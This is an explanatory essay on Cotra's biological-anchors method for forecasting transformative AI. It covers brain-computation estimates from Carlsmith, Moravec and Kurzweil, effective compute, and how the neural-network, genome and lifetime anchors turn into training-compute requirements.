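# Biological anchors for the computing needs of transformative AI, and what a hardware slowdown would do to timelines

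## What is a biological anchor, and why count computation?

A biological anchor is an amount of computation, taken from biology, that a forecaster uses as a guess at how much is needed to train a very capable AI system. It might be the number of operations a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, or the number that all animal nervous systems performed during evolution. The biological-anchors method combines this figure with trends in the price of computing to estimate the year somebody could afford that much computation. Its fullest version is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which gave a median date of 2052. Cotra was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving.

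Open Philanthropy wanted to estimate when transformative AI would arrive because the date would affect its strategy, Cotra told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview. If the chance of arrival within 10 to 20 years was in the tens of percent, the organisation could fund work aimed at existing companies and techniques. If transformative AI was at least 40 years away, it would do better to talk to the parents of future AI researchers. The date also depends on how fast computing gets cheaper, so the same method can be used to estimate the delay if chips stopped improving.

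### Training, running and counting operations

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky explains training using the example of a network that tells photos of dogs from photos of cats. Because nobody can write complete instructions for that job, engineers start with random parameters and feed in a million labelled photos. After each photo, a program slightly adjusts the parameters to make the right answer more likely on similar photos. Running the trained network, also called inference, means putting in a new photo and reading the answer without changing the parameters.

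Training and running a model both consist of arithmetic. FLOP counts the arithmetic operations in a job, and FLOP/s measures how many a machine performs per second. In a simple network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition every time the network processes an input. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.5 billion parameters, so it needs about 3 billion FLOP to process each token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Training takes more computation per token because the computer must also calculate how each parameter should change. A common rule of thumb is 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Training a model of GPT-2's size on 10 billion tokens would then take 6 × 1.5 billion × 10 billion, or 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A chip that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need about ten days to do this. Writing a thousand-token page with the finished model takes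 about 3 × 10¹² FLOP, one thirty-millionth of the training total.

Gaps of that size are easier to handle in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, two are a factor of a hundred, and a doubling is about 0.3 orders of magnitude. The gap between training the model and writing the page is about 7.5 orders of magnitude. Cotra's estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative system spread over about 22, so a rule of thumb that is off by a factor of two matters little.

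The last piece is the scaling law, a regular relation between how much computation goes into training and how well the model performs. The usual yardstick is loss, a measure of error. For a language model, loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. Over a wide range, loss falls as a power of computation:

loss = k × C^(−a)

Here C is training computation, and k and a are constants that researchers fit to data. (Real curves also level off towards a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly.) If a is 0.05, ten times the computation multiplies loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which cuts it by about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the computation. These returns are small, but they are steady enough to use in a forecast.

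A scaling law does not, however, specify how low the loss must be for a model to do a scientist's job. The case for turning to biology is that the human brain is the only system known to reach that level, so the computation behind it offers at least a rough idea of where on the curve to look.

### What counts as transformative

Cotra's target is transformative AI (TAI), meaning software whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. The wording goes back to Karnofsky's 2016 definition, which *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists alongside several alternatives, including one that requires AI to replace humans in at least half of economically useful work. The same paper says it is far from obvious what would count as a change "comparable to the industrial revolution".

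Cotra defines TAI as AI that would make the world economy double every two and a half years, instead of about every 25 as it does now. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives Cotra's threshold as growth in world output of roughly 20–30% a year. That is slightly lower, since doubling in two and a half years means growth of about 32% a year, but either rate is around ten times today's.

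Artificial general intelligence (AGI) differs from TAI, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Cotra takes AGI to mean a program that can do everything a human can do, as well as a human can. TAI is defined by its effect rather than its abilities, so a collection of specialised systems that together automated enough work would be TAI even if none of them was an AGI. An AGI that its owners never let out of the laboratory would not be TAI.

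Filan objected that defining AI by its effect gives very little idea of what the program looks like. Cotra agreed, and the point matters for the method because nobody can work out how much computation training would take from an economic effect alone. The report therefore narrows the target to a *transformative model*, meaning one trained model that would set off the transition if people ran many copies of it. Cotra pictured a virtual human who could do a remote worker's range of tasks about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as the worker. She thought this was slightly more than necessary, since a transformative model could be superhuman at some tasks, have gaps in others, and be somewhat less capable than a person overall.

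The forecast date is the year in which training such a model becomes affordable. TAI might arrive earlier, if several cheaper, specialised models are transformative together, or later, if the training data or suitable simulated environments are not yet available.

### Effective compute

What a developer can train depends on how much money goes in, how much computation a dollar buys, and how much the algorithms get out of each operation. Multiplied together, these give effective compute:

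effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Multiplying the first two factors gives physical computation, in FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency has no units and is set to 1 in some base year. If later methods reach the same performance with a tenth of the computation, algorithmic efficiency has risen to 10. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a training run at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, with algorithms ten times as efficient as in the base year. The run uses 10²⁶ FLOP of physical computation, but its effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP, the amount the base-year methods would have needed to produce the same result.

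Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(effective compute) = log(spending) + log(FLOP per dollar) + log(algorithmic efficiency)

Growth rates therefore add when they are stated in orders of magnitude per year. In an example with invented round figures, spending triples each year (0.48 orders of magnitude), price-performance, the computation a dollar buys, rises by a third (0.12), and algorithmic efficiency multiplies by 2.5 (0.40). The total is 1.0, so effective compute grows tenfold a year. If price-performance stopped improving and the other two rates stayed the same, the total would fall to 0.88, and each further factor of ten would take nearly 14 months instead of 12. The same freeze would remove a much larger share of the total if spending and algorithmic efficiency were growing more slowly.

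The formula is true by definition, but a change in one factor can change the others. Better results attract more money, and researchers need computation to test new algorithms. Cotra projected each factor separately. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a later model that builds on Cotra's, makes hardware and algorithms improve in response to research spending, which grows faster as AGI approaches. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that Epoch AI hosts, also makes hardware and algorithmic progress depend on research and development. All three models use the same basic accounting.

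### Why treat computation as the bottleneck?

Progress in AI also needs data, ideas and people, but the argument for basing a forecast on computation alone starts with convenience. In a 2022 guide to Cotra's report, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that computation has a standard unit, while "data" and "algorithms" do not. Forecasters can therefore measure computation and extrapolate it.

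By Epoch AI's figures, computation had also increased 10-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012. The comparison somewhat favors computation, because the 44-fold figure covers only computer vision and much of the growth in computation came from bigger budgets, but the gap is eight orders of magnitude.

The most substantial argument for counting computation is historical. Researchers proposed many of the methods behind modern AI decades before they worked, and the methods became competitive only when computers were powerful enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec made an earlier version of this argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Between 1960 and 1990, computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, a million instructions per second. Budgets had shrunk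 and more groups shared them, so researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to recognise speech, read print and steer cars across the country.

Much else changed in the 1990s, so the timing alone is weak evidence. Chess is a better test. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the decades when the rest of the field stalled, and chess programs kept improving. Moravec attributes this to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine. But chess is unusually well suited to brute search, and the same approach may not work for every intellectual task.

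Plenty of people in the field disagreed at the time. In a short memoir, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were already powerful enough. McCarthy joked that the field lacked a couple of Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, a forecast built on computation measures the wrong thing. Karnofsky considers the method the most informative one available, but he allows for a milder version of the worry. Money for chips does not by itself let an AI make a huge number of attempts at a task such as original scientific research, and setting that up could prove prohibitively hard.

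Epoch AI reads the assumption more generously, as giving a soft upper bound on the computation needed for TAI. Training one giant model is an unusually brute-force route, and somebody may first find a way that needs less computation. This reading depends on whether training one giant model can produce TAI at all.

### From running a mind to training one

Forecasters were comparing computers with brains long before Cotra. Moravec began in the early 1970s, and by 1998 he was basing his argument on the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the whole retina would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so Moravec put it at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He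 then extrapolated the falling price of computing and estimated that this much power would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

Moravec's earlier estimates of the brain's computing power were lower. In 1974 he put it at 10¹² operations per second and predicted a machine to match it in about ten years, given an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. In the 1980s he raised the estimate to 10¹³ and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. In the quarter-century after 1974, his estimate rose a hundredfold and the predicted date became about four decades later. Most of that delay came from a change in his funding assumption. No Apollo programme for AI appeared, and he instead based the date on when ordinary machines would become cheap enough.

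The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the approach famous. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that the trend to watch was computing speed per unit of cost, not the number of transistors on a chip, and traced it back through vacuum tubes, relays and mechanical calculators. He estimated that it had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and was doubling every year by 2001. In an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second and projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing speed around 2023.

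These forecasts predict when a computer could *run* something like a human mind if somebody had the program. In a piece for Edge, Kurzweil described the hardware part of the case as widely accepted and the software part as more controversial. Cotra objected that forecasts of this kind, which tended to put AGI between 2010 and 2030, left out the computation needed to find the program. In machine learning, the program is found through training, which can take millions of times more computation than a single use, as the GPT-2 example shows.

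Cotra therefore estimated how much computation the search would take. This raises the computing requirement by many orders of magnitude, but it also raises the amount a developer could justify spending. Moravec assumed a price of about $1,000 per machine because a machine that replaces one worker has to cost less than the worker. A developer can copy a trained model without limit, so a single training run could be worth billions of dollars or more. Moravec anticipated part of this in 1998, when he imagined that factory supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own processor would do the learning for a whole line of robots.

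Biology is a less clear guide to how much computation that search takes, because nobody trained the human brain the way engineers train a network. One could count the computation in a single childhood or in all of evolution since the first neurons, and Cotra's six anchors range from the first to the second.

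## How much computation does the human brain perform?

Most of Cotra's anchors depend on how much computation a human brain performs each second. Cotra took that figure from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a companion study for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities. He gave a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

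The brain does not do floating-point arithmetic, so any estimate of its computation in FLOP/s depends on how much biological detail a computer would have to reproduce. In a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons, 10¹⁸ for a network of individually firing neurons and 10⁴³ for a model that follows single molecules. Carlsmith asked only how many FLOP/s would let a computer do any cognitive task a brain can do, regardless of how the computer works internally. By that standard, a model can leave out anything within a cell that does not affect the signals the cell sends to others.

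He used four methods, one of them in two versions:

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between brain cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional (visual cortex) | Programs that classify images | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Functional (retina) | Programs that do some of the retina's work | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Limit | The brain's energy supply | Ceiling of 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
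| Communication | Traffic between brain cells | From 10¹⁴ or less to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

### Counting spikes

Carlsmith gives the mechanistic method the most weight. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels to the synapses where it connects with other neurons. Each arriving spike makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The cost of modelling this traffic is:

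FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. How often spikes reach them is less certain, and many older estimates assumed 10 or even 100 times a second. Energy use suggests a much lower rate. A 2003 calculation put the average neuron in the cortex at 0.16 spikes a second. By that calculation, a rate of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimates 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second. Taking 2 as the upper limit would only double the top of the range.

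The simplest model charges one FLOP per spike, because the computer only has to add a number, the strength of the synapse, to a running total for the receiving neuron. The high-end charge is 100 FLOP. That covers one published estimate of 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, with room for other complications. The extremes are then:

- low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s
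- high: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Values near the middle, such as 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, 0.3 spikes a second and 10 FLOP per spike, give about 10¹⁵.

The computer must also work out when each of the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons fires. Applying a simple cutoff rule 100 times a second takes 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the flow of charged particles through a neuron's membrane, takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith thinks matching the brain's abilities doesn't require this much detail. Learning adds perhaps 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. Other signals, such as the larger molecules that neurons release to influence whole groups of cells, tend to be slower, rarer or less precisely aimed, so he expects them to add little.

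The agreement between these components is weaker evidence than it looks, because he did not estimate them independently. He started from one FLOP per spike and checked that a margin of one or two orders of magnitude would cover the rest. The method also counts no computation for a synapse when no spike is arriving. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update.

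### Checks from vision, energy and communication

The functional method avoids some of these choices by starting with a program that does one of the brain's tasks. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that rate the program uses 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that human-level classification would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and use 1% of the visual cortex's capacity. The visual cortex holds perhaps 1–10% of the brain's neurons, so classification would use 0.01–0.1% of the brain's capacity. Scaling up gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

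He calls the inputs to this calculation "very made-up". They are hard to improve because the visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, so nobody can say what share of it an image classifier replaces.

The retina's function is clearer, but estimates based on it vary even more. Scaling up Moravec's figure for edge and motion detection to the whole brain gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations a second. Scaling up neural networks that predict the retina's output gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Those networks capture more of what the retina does, but their designers were not trying to make them as small as possible.

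The limit method uses Landauer's principle, by which erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each FLOP erased a single bit, a perfectly efficient computer on the same power could do 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. With the multiplier circuits in current chips, which erase many more bits per operation, this limit falls to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

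This is a ceiling only if the brain erases at least as many bits as a computer would to do the same work. In principle, a system can do a lot of computation while erasing very few bits. But several experts told Carlsmith that the true requirement was probably far below the ceiling.

Carlsmith's summary of the study, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), gives two calculations for the communication method, neither of which he had checked. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought the brain moved information no better than a V100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. AI Impacts instead compared spikes with the links a supercomputer can follow through a network each second. It estimated that the brain handles the equivalent of 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ links a second. Eight leading supercomputers had roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s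 for each link per second, and the same ratio would give the brain 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

### Could the figure be far off?

A 2020 experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues is the most concrete reason to think 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could be much too low. They trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed computer simulation of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers and about 10⁷ FLOP for each millisecond of activity. Carlsmith calculates that this amounts to 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain, which is two million times his central estimate.

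Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, which makes a neuron's response to its inputs more complicated. When the researchers removed its effects from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

The result is stronger evidence about how hard it is to predict a neuron than about what the brain can do. The researchers tried to match individual spikes to the millisecond, which may be more precision than thinking requires, and they expected a smaller network might do the same job. Predicting a system can also take far more computation than the system usefully performs. For example, meteorologists use supercomputers to forecast hurricanes, although a hurricane could not do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested teaching a living neuron to recognise handwritten digits as a better test. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could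 do this.

The structure of neurons also gives a reason to doubt such a high figure. Much of the extra complexity arises in the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives most of its input. Suppose a neuron adds 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each add 100 inputs and apply their own function, and the cell body then combines the results in the same way, the total rises only to 1,120. A dendritic tree cannot have more branching points than inputs, which limits how far the total can grow. The argument is weaker if the computer must update every branch each millisecond, even when no spikes arrive, because the computation required could then rise a hundredfold or more.

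The estimate could also be too high. Someone who naively applied the mechanistic method to a V100 might count one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle. The chip has 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at a billion cycles a second, so they would estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what it delivers. Counting synapses may involve the same mistake. Brains seem to use many unreliable neurons to represent one quantity, and one study found that about ten variables describe most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons. Carlsmith found the arguments for a lower figure stronger overall, though he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favored that view.

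Later work has not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, within a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and attributes the spread to disagreement over which brain events count as operations.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher range, from 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and a second estimate of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s based on the brain's storage capacity. The range comes from counting 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per neuron, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, which is the fastest a neuron could fire. Average firing rates are at least a hundred times lower, and probably a thousand, so that range is closer to a theoretical peak than to what a brain does in normal use.

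### What 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would buy

Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computation to counting the bricks in an existing bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need fewer. Similarly, the brain is only one example of a system that can do what people do, so the amount of computation it uses may not be the minimum needed.

Having that much hardware is not the same as having a mind. In 2020, the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, already performed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, some 400 times the central estimate, but nobody had the software to run a mind on it. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. By 2020, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and computing power was not the main obstacle. *State of Brain Emulation Report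 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes newer models that reproduce specific worm behaviours, but still treats which biological details a faithful copy needs as an open question.

FLOP/s also doesn't measure memory or the speed at which data moves. Carlsmith assumes that a computer has enough of both, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain more than processing power does.

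### From a brain to a transformative model

Cotra needs to estimate how much computation it takes to run a transformative model. The same model can process a page in milliseconds on a fast machine or in hours on a slow one, so its FLOP/s depends on the hardware. Cotra therefore measures computation per *subjective second*, the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can process in one second.

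People read about three or four words a second. A subjective second for a language model is therefore the time it takes to process that many words, or roughly five tokens. GPT-2 uses about 3 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, which makes 1.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per subjective second. A chip that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would finish in 0.15 milliseconds, and a slower chip would take longer to do the same amount of computation.

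Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model is 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, about 670,000 times GPT-2's figure and ten times Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. The factor of ten is there because Cotra expected a model built with 2020 methods to need somewhat more computation than the brain for the same abilities, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine nervous systems.

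*GATE* makes a similar correction. It converts 10¹⁵ FLOP/s into about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, then raises this to 10²⁴ for the hardest tasks on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. That is about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, with two orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side.

Both corrections are judgements, with arguments on each side. The brain's energy efficiency does not show that it gets more out of each operation than an engineered system could. Evolution had to fit the brain inside a skull, run it on 20 watts and build it from slow, unreliable cells. An engineer without these constraints might find a design that needs fewer operations. Cotra's factor of ten is still small compared with the four orders of magnitude in the mechanistic range, and Cotra treated 10¹⁶ as the middle of a wide distribution.

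## How do the six anchors become a training requirement?

Running a transformative model would take about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, by Cotra's central estimate. Training multiplies that by the amount of experience the model needs. For four of the six anchors, Cotra estimates the total with one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points a model of that size needs, where a data point is one useful piece of feedback. H is the effective horizon length, the subjective seconds of experience per data point. Multiplying H by the number of data points gives the total experience in subjective seconds, and multiplying that by F gives the training requirement in FLOP.

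The three neural-network anchors use this formula with a short, a medium and a long horizon. The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but assumes far fewer parameters. The lifetime and evolution anchors take the total directly from biology instead of using the formula.

### A worked example

Cotra estimated P from F. In most neural networks, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations each time the network processes an input (a forward pass). A model working at human speed would need between 0.1 and 10 passes a second. The low end is about how often a spike reaches a synapse in the brain, and the high end matches the reaction time of a fighter pilot. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model that runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra centred the estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, roughly the number of synapses in the brain.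 This is in the lower half of the range because engineers would try to limit the number of parameters so that the model needs less training data.

The exponent α controls how quickly the need for data grows with the size of the model. If α is 1, doubling the parameters doubles the data, which is what much of the theory of machine learning predicts. Experiments on language models had given 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, and a broader set of experiments had given 1.39. Cotra's middle value was 0.8, at which a model ten times larger needs about 6.3 times the data. K is a constant that comes from past training runs, and one of Cotra's examples sets it at 1,700. With these values:

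data points = 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴

training FLOP = 10¹⁶ × H × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ = 6.5 × 10³⁰ × H

This is about two data points per parameter. The result then depends on H. Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges, each covering a factor of a thousand:

| Horizon | Range | Midpoint | FLOP from the calculation above | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ |
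| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸ |

Each midpoint is halfway along its range on a logarithmic scale. The hand calculation gives results 2 to 20 times higher than the published medians, partly because the figure of 1,700 comes from an example about a much smaller model. Cotra also combined whole probability distributions for F, P, K and α instead of multiplying one value of each. Neither difference matters much compared with the choice of horizon, which changes the answer by six or seven orders of magnitude.

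Model size affects the result twice, since a larger model takes more compute to run and needs more data. If F and P both rise tenfold, training FLOP rises by 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63 times. The range of four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate of the brain's compute therefore becomes a range of about seven in the training requirement.

### How long is the effective horizon?

The effective horizon length is how much experience a model needs before it is clear whether a change to it helped or hurt. Cotra named it as the biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on Cotra's report, illustrates it with a slot machine, where the player knows the result in a second, and a new company, where the founder may wait ten years.

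The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. A customer-service call lasts several minutes, but much of learning to handle one is learning to produce sensible English, and a model can get feedback on that with every word. A game of Dota 2, a team battle game, takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program reached a high standard with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

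Cotra thought short-horizon models could automate, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of the economically valuable work people do. The examples included answering calls, writing routine code, booking appointments and tying knots in a factory. These jobs break up into short, fairly repetitive pieces that are easy to judge.

The case for a longer horizon starts with how slowly neural networks learn. DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, trained for 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players train for a few years. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. It was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that depends on language. A transformative model would face jobs and research problems that its training data did not cover, so it would have to learn new skills about as efficiently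 as people do.

Cotra doubted that researchers could write such an efficient learning procedure by hand. They would more likely need meta-learning, in which an ordinary training procedure searches for a model with its own, better way of learning. Natural selection did something similar when it produced animals that learn quickly. An animal's survival and reproduction showed how well its brain worked, and over most of the relevant history a generation lasted months or years. If it takes that long to find out which of two brains learns better, each data point in meta-learning might also need months or years of experience.

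One way to train such a model would be to put many copies of it in a rich simulated world, where they compete and cooperate for several subjective years at a time. Another would be to let the model work on a theorem or a novel for a few subjective years and give it feedback only at the end. The model would have to run thousands of times faster than a person, or training would take far too long.

Cotra tested the formula on a smaller problem, learning an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour, 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, which puts the model between a bee and a mouse. Training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Nobody had spent that much on such a model, so the formula could explain why meta-learning had achieved little by 2020. This is only weak support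 for the formula, because meta-learning would also have achieved little if it had some basic flaw.

### Ways to shorten the horizon

Researchers may be able to avoid waiting years for each data point. People who know which actions tend to pay off later can reward those actions immediately, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together to make a long-term decision. Some short lessons may carry over to longer problems without extra training. For example, a model that has learned the rules of addition from small numbers could apply them to numbers of any length.

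Long-horizon lessons may also be simple enough to need very few examples. Cotra imagines a program that has to learn to move a complicated body and also to discover that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. Suppose it needs a million one-step data points to learn to walk and only ten 10,000-step data points to learn which way to go. The average horizon is then:

(1,000,000 × 1 + 10 × 10,000) / 1,000,010 ≈ 1.1 steps

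With these invented numbers, the long lesson adds only 10% to the training compute. If instead 1% of the data points had to last a year, the average horizon would be at least 3.7 days, which falls in Cotra's medium range.

Another of Cotra's models uses ten timescales, from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times longer than the one before. A fixed share of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on. The average horizon is about 15 minutes if the share is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody knew which share was realistic, and Cotra found that different intuitions about the mix of timescales explained much of the disagreement over when TAI would arrive.

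Later experiments support part of the formula. According to *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* (2023), training computation in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, also follows a power law in model size, with a similar exponent. The multiplier that Cotra calls effective horizon length varied a lot from one environment to another. But in a toy task based on handwritten digits, the need for data was not simply proportional to the horizon. It had a fixed part as well:

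data needed = a + b × H

If a is a hundred times b, lengthening the horizon from 1 step to 10 raises the amount of data by only 9%, whereas Cotra's formula would raise the training compute tenfold. At very long horizons the second term is much larger than the first, so compute grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, as in Cotra's formula. The toy task also leaves out rare rewards, which could increase the compute needed for real long-horizon training.

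### The genome anchor

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, far too little to list the strength of every synapse. Evolution therefore searched among compact sets of instructions for growing a brain, a much smaller space than that of all possible brains. The genome anchor assumes that researchers could run a comparable search. It sets P at 7.5 × 10⁸, one parameter for each byte, and keeps F at 10¹⁶. The horizon is between 1 and 32 years, with a midpoint of about five.

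Cotra's median for this anchor is 3 × 10³³ FLOP, more than four orders of magnitude below the long-horizon neural network's, almost entirely because this anchor has fewer parameters. With K at 1,700, the hand calculation gives about 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is again too high.

Nobody knew how to build such a model. Each parameter would have to take part in more than 10 million operations per subjective second, compared with at most about 1,000 in the networks of the time. If such a compact design were easy to find, researchers would already have used it to save money. Cotra also applied the genome anchor to the video-game example. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so a mouse-sized version would need 7.5 × 10⁸ hour-long data points and cost less than $3 million. Several groups had tried to build models that learn new games in minutes, and at that price one of them should have succeeded.

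Cotra found another reading of the genome anchor more plausible, in which the model is an ordinary large network and the size of the genome indicates how much of its training needs a long horizon. If all the information evolution accumulated over generations fits in 750 megabytes, there may not be much to learn at that timescale.

Astral Codex Ten objects that the size of a genome is a poor guide to what it can do. The Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than a human's, and much of the human genome describes proteins for organs such as the kidney. The effect on the estimate is smaller than these examples suggest. If only a tenth of the genome matters for the brain, the requirement falls by a factor of 10^0.8, or about six. A genome fifty times larger would raise it only 23-fold. The more serious difficulty is that engineers would have to let each candidate genome grow into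 a working brain before testing it, and they might not have as much time as evolution did.

### The lifetime anchor

A person reaches peak productivity about a billion seconds, or 32 years, after birth. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. That is only about ten times the computation DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, and it would have cost roughly $10 million in 2020.

Cotra raised the figure a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, and described the choice as somewhat arbitrary. The best evidence for an increase is that models need far more data than people. At human reading speed, GPT-3's training text would fill about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar played StarCraft for 10,000 lifetimes. A child may also start with knowledge that evolution built into the brain, such as a rough grasp of faces, language and how objects move. A model has to learn this from scratch unless programmers find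 a way to build it in.

Two further reasons concern how far engineers lag behind nature. First, if a model needs ten times as much computation to run as a brain, it also needs more training data, so the training computation rises about a hundredfold. Second, Cotra compared a lifetime of learning to the energy needed to manufacture something, rather than the energy needed to run it. In a brief survey of human technologies and their natural counterparts, Paul Christiano had found that the human versions were typically 3 to 5 orders of magnitude worse on manufacturing cost and 1 to 3 worse on energy use.

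These reasons overlap. For instance, built-in knowledge may partly explain why children need less data than models, so counting both in full would exaggerate the gap. The manufacturing comparison is also a loose analogy. Still, most of the evidence supports an upward adjustment, and the hundredfold gap in data for GPT-3 accounts for two of the three orders of magnitude.

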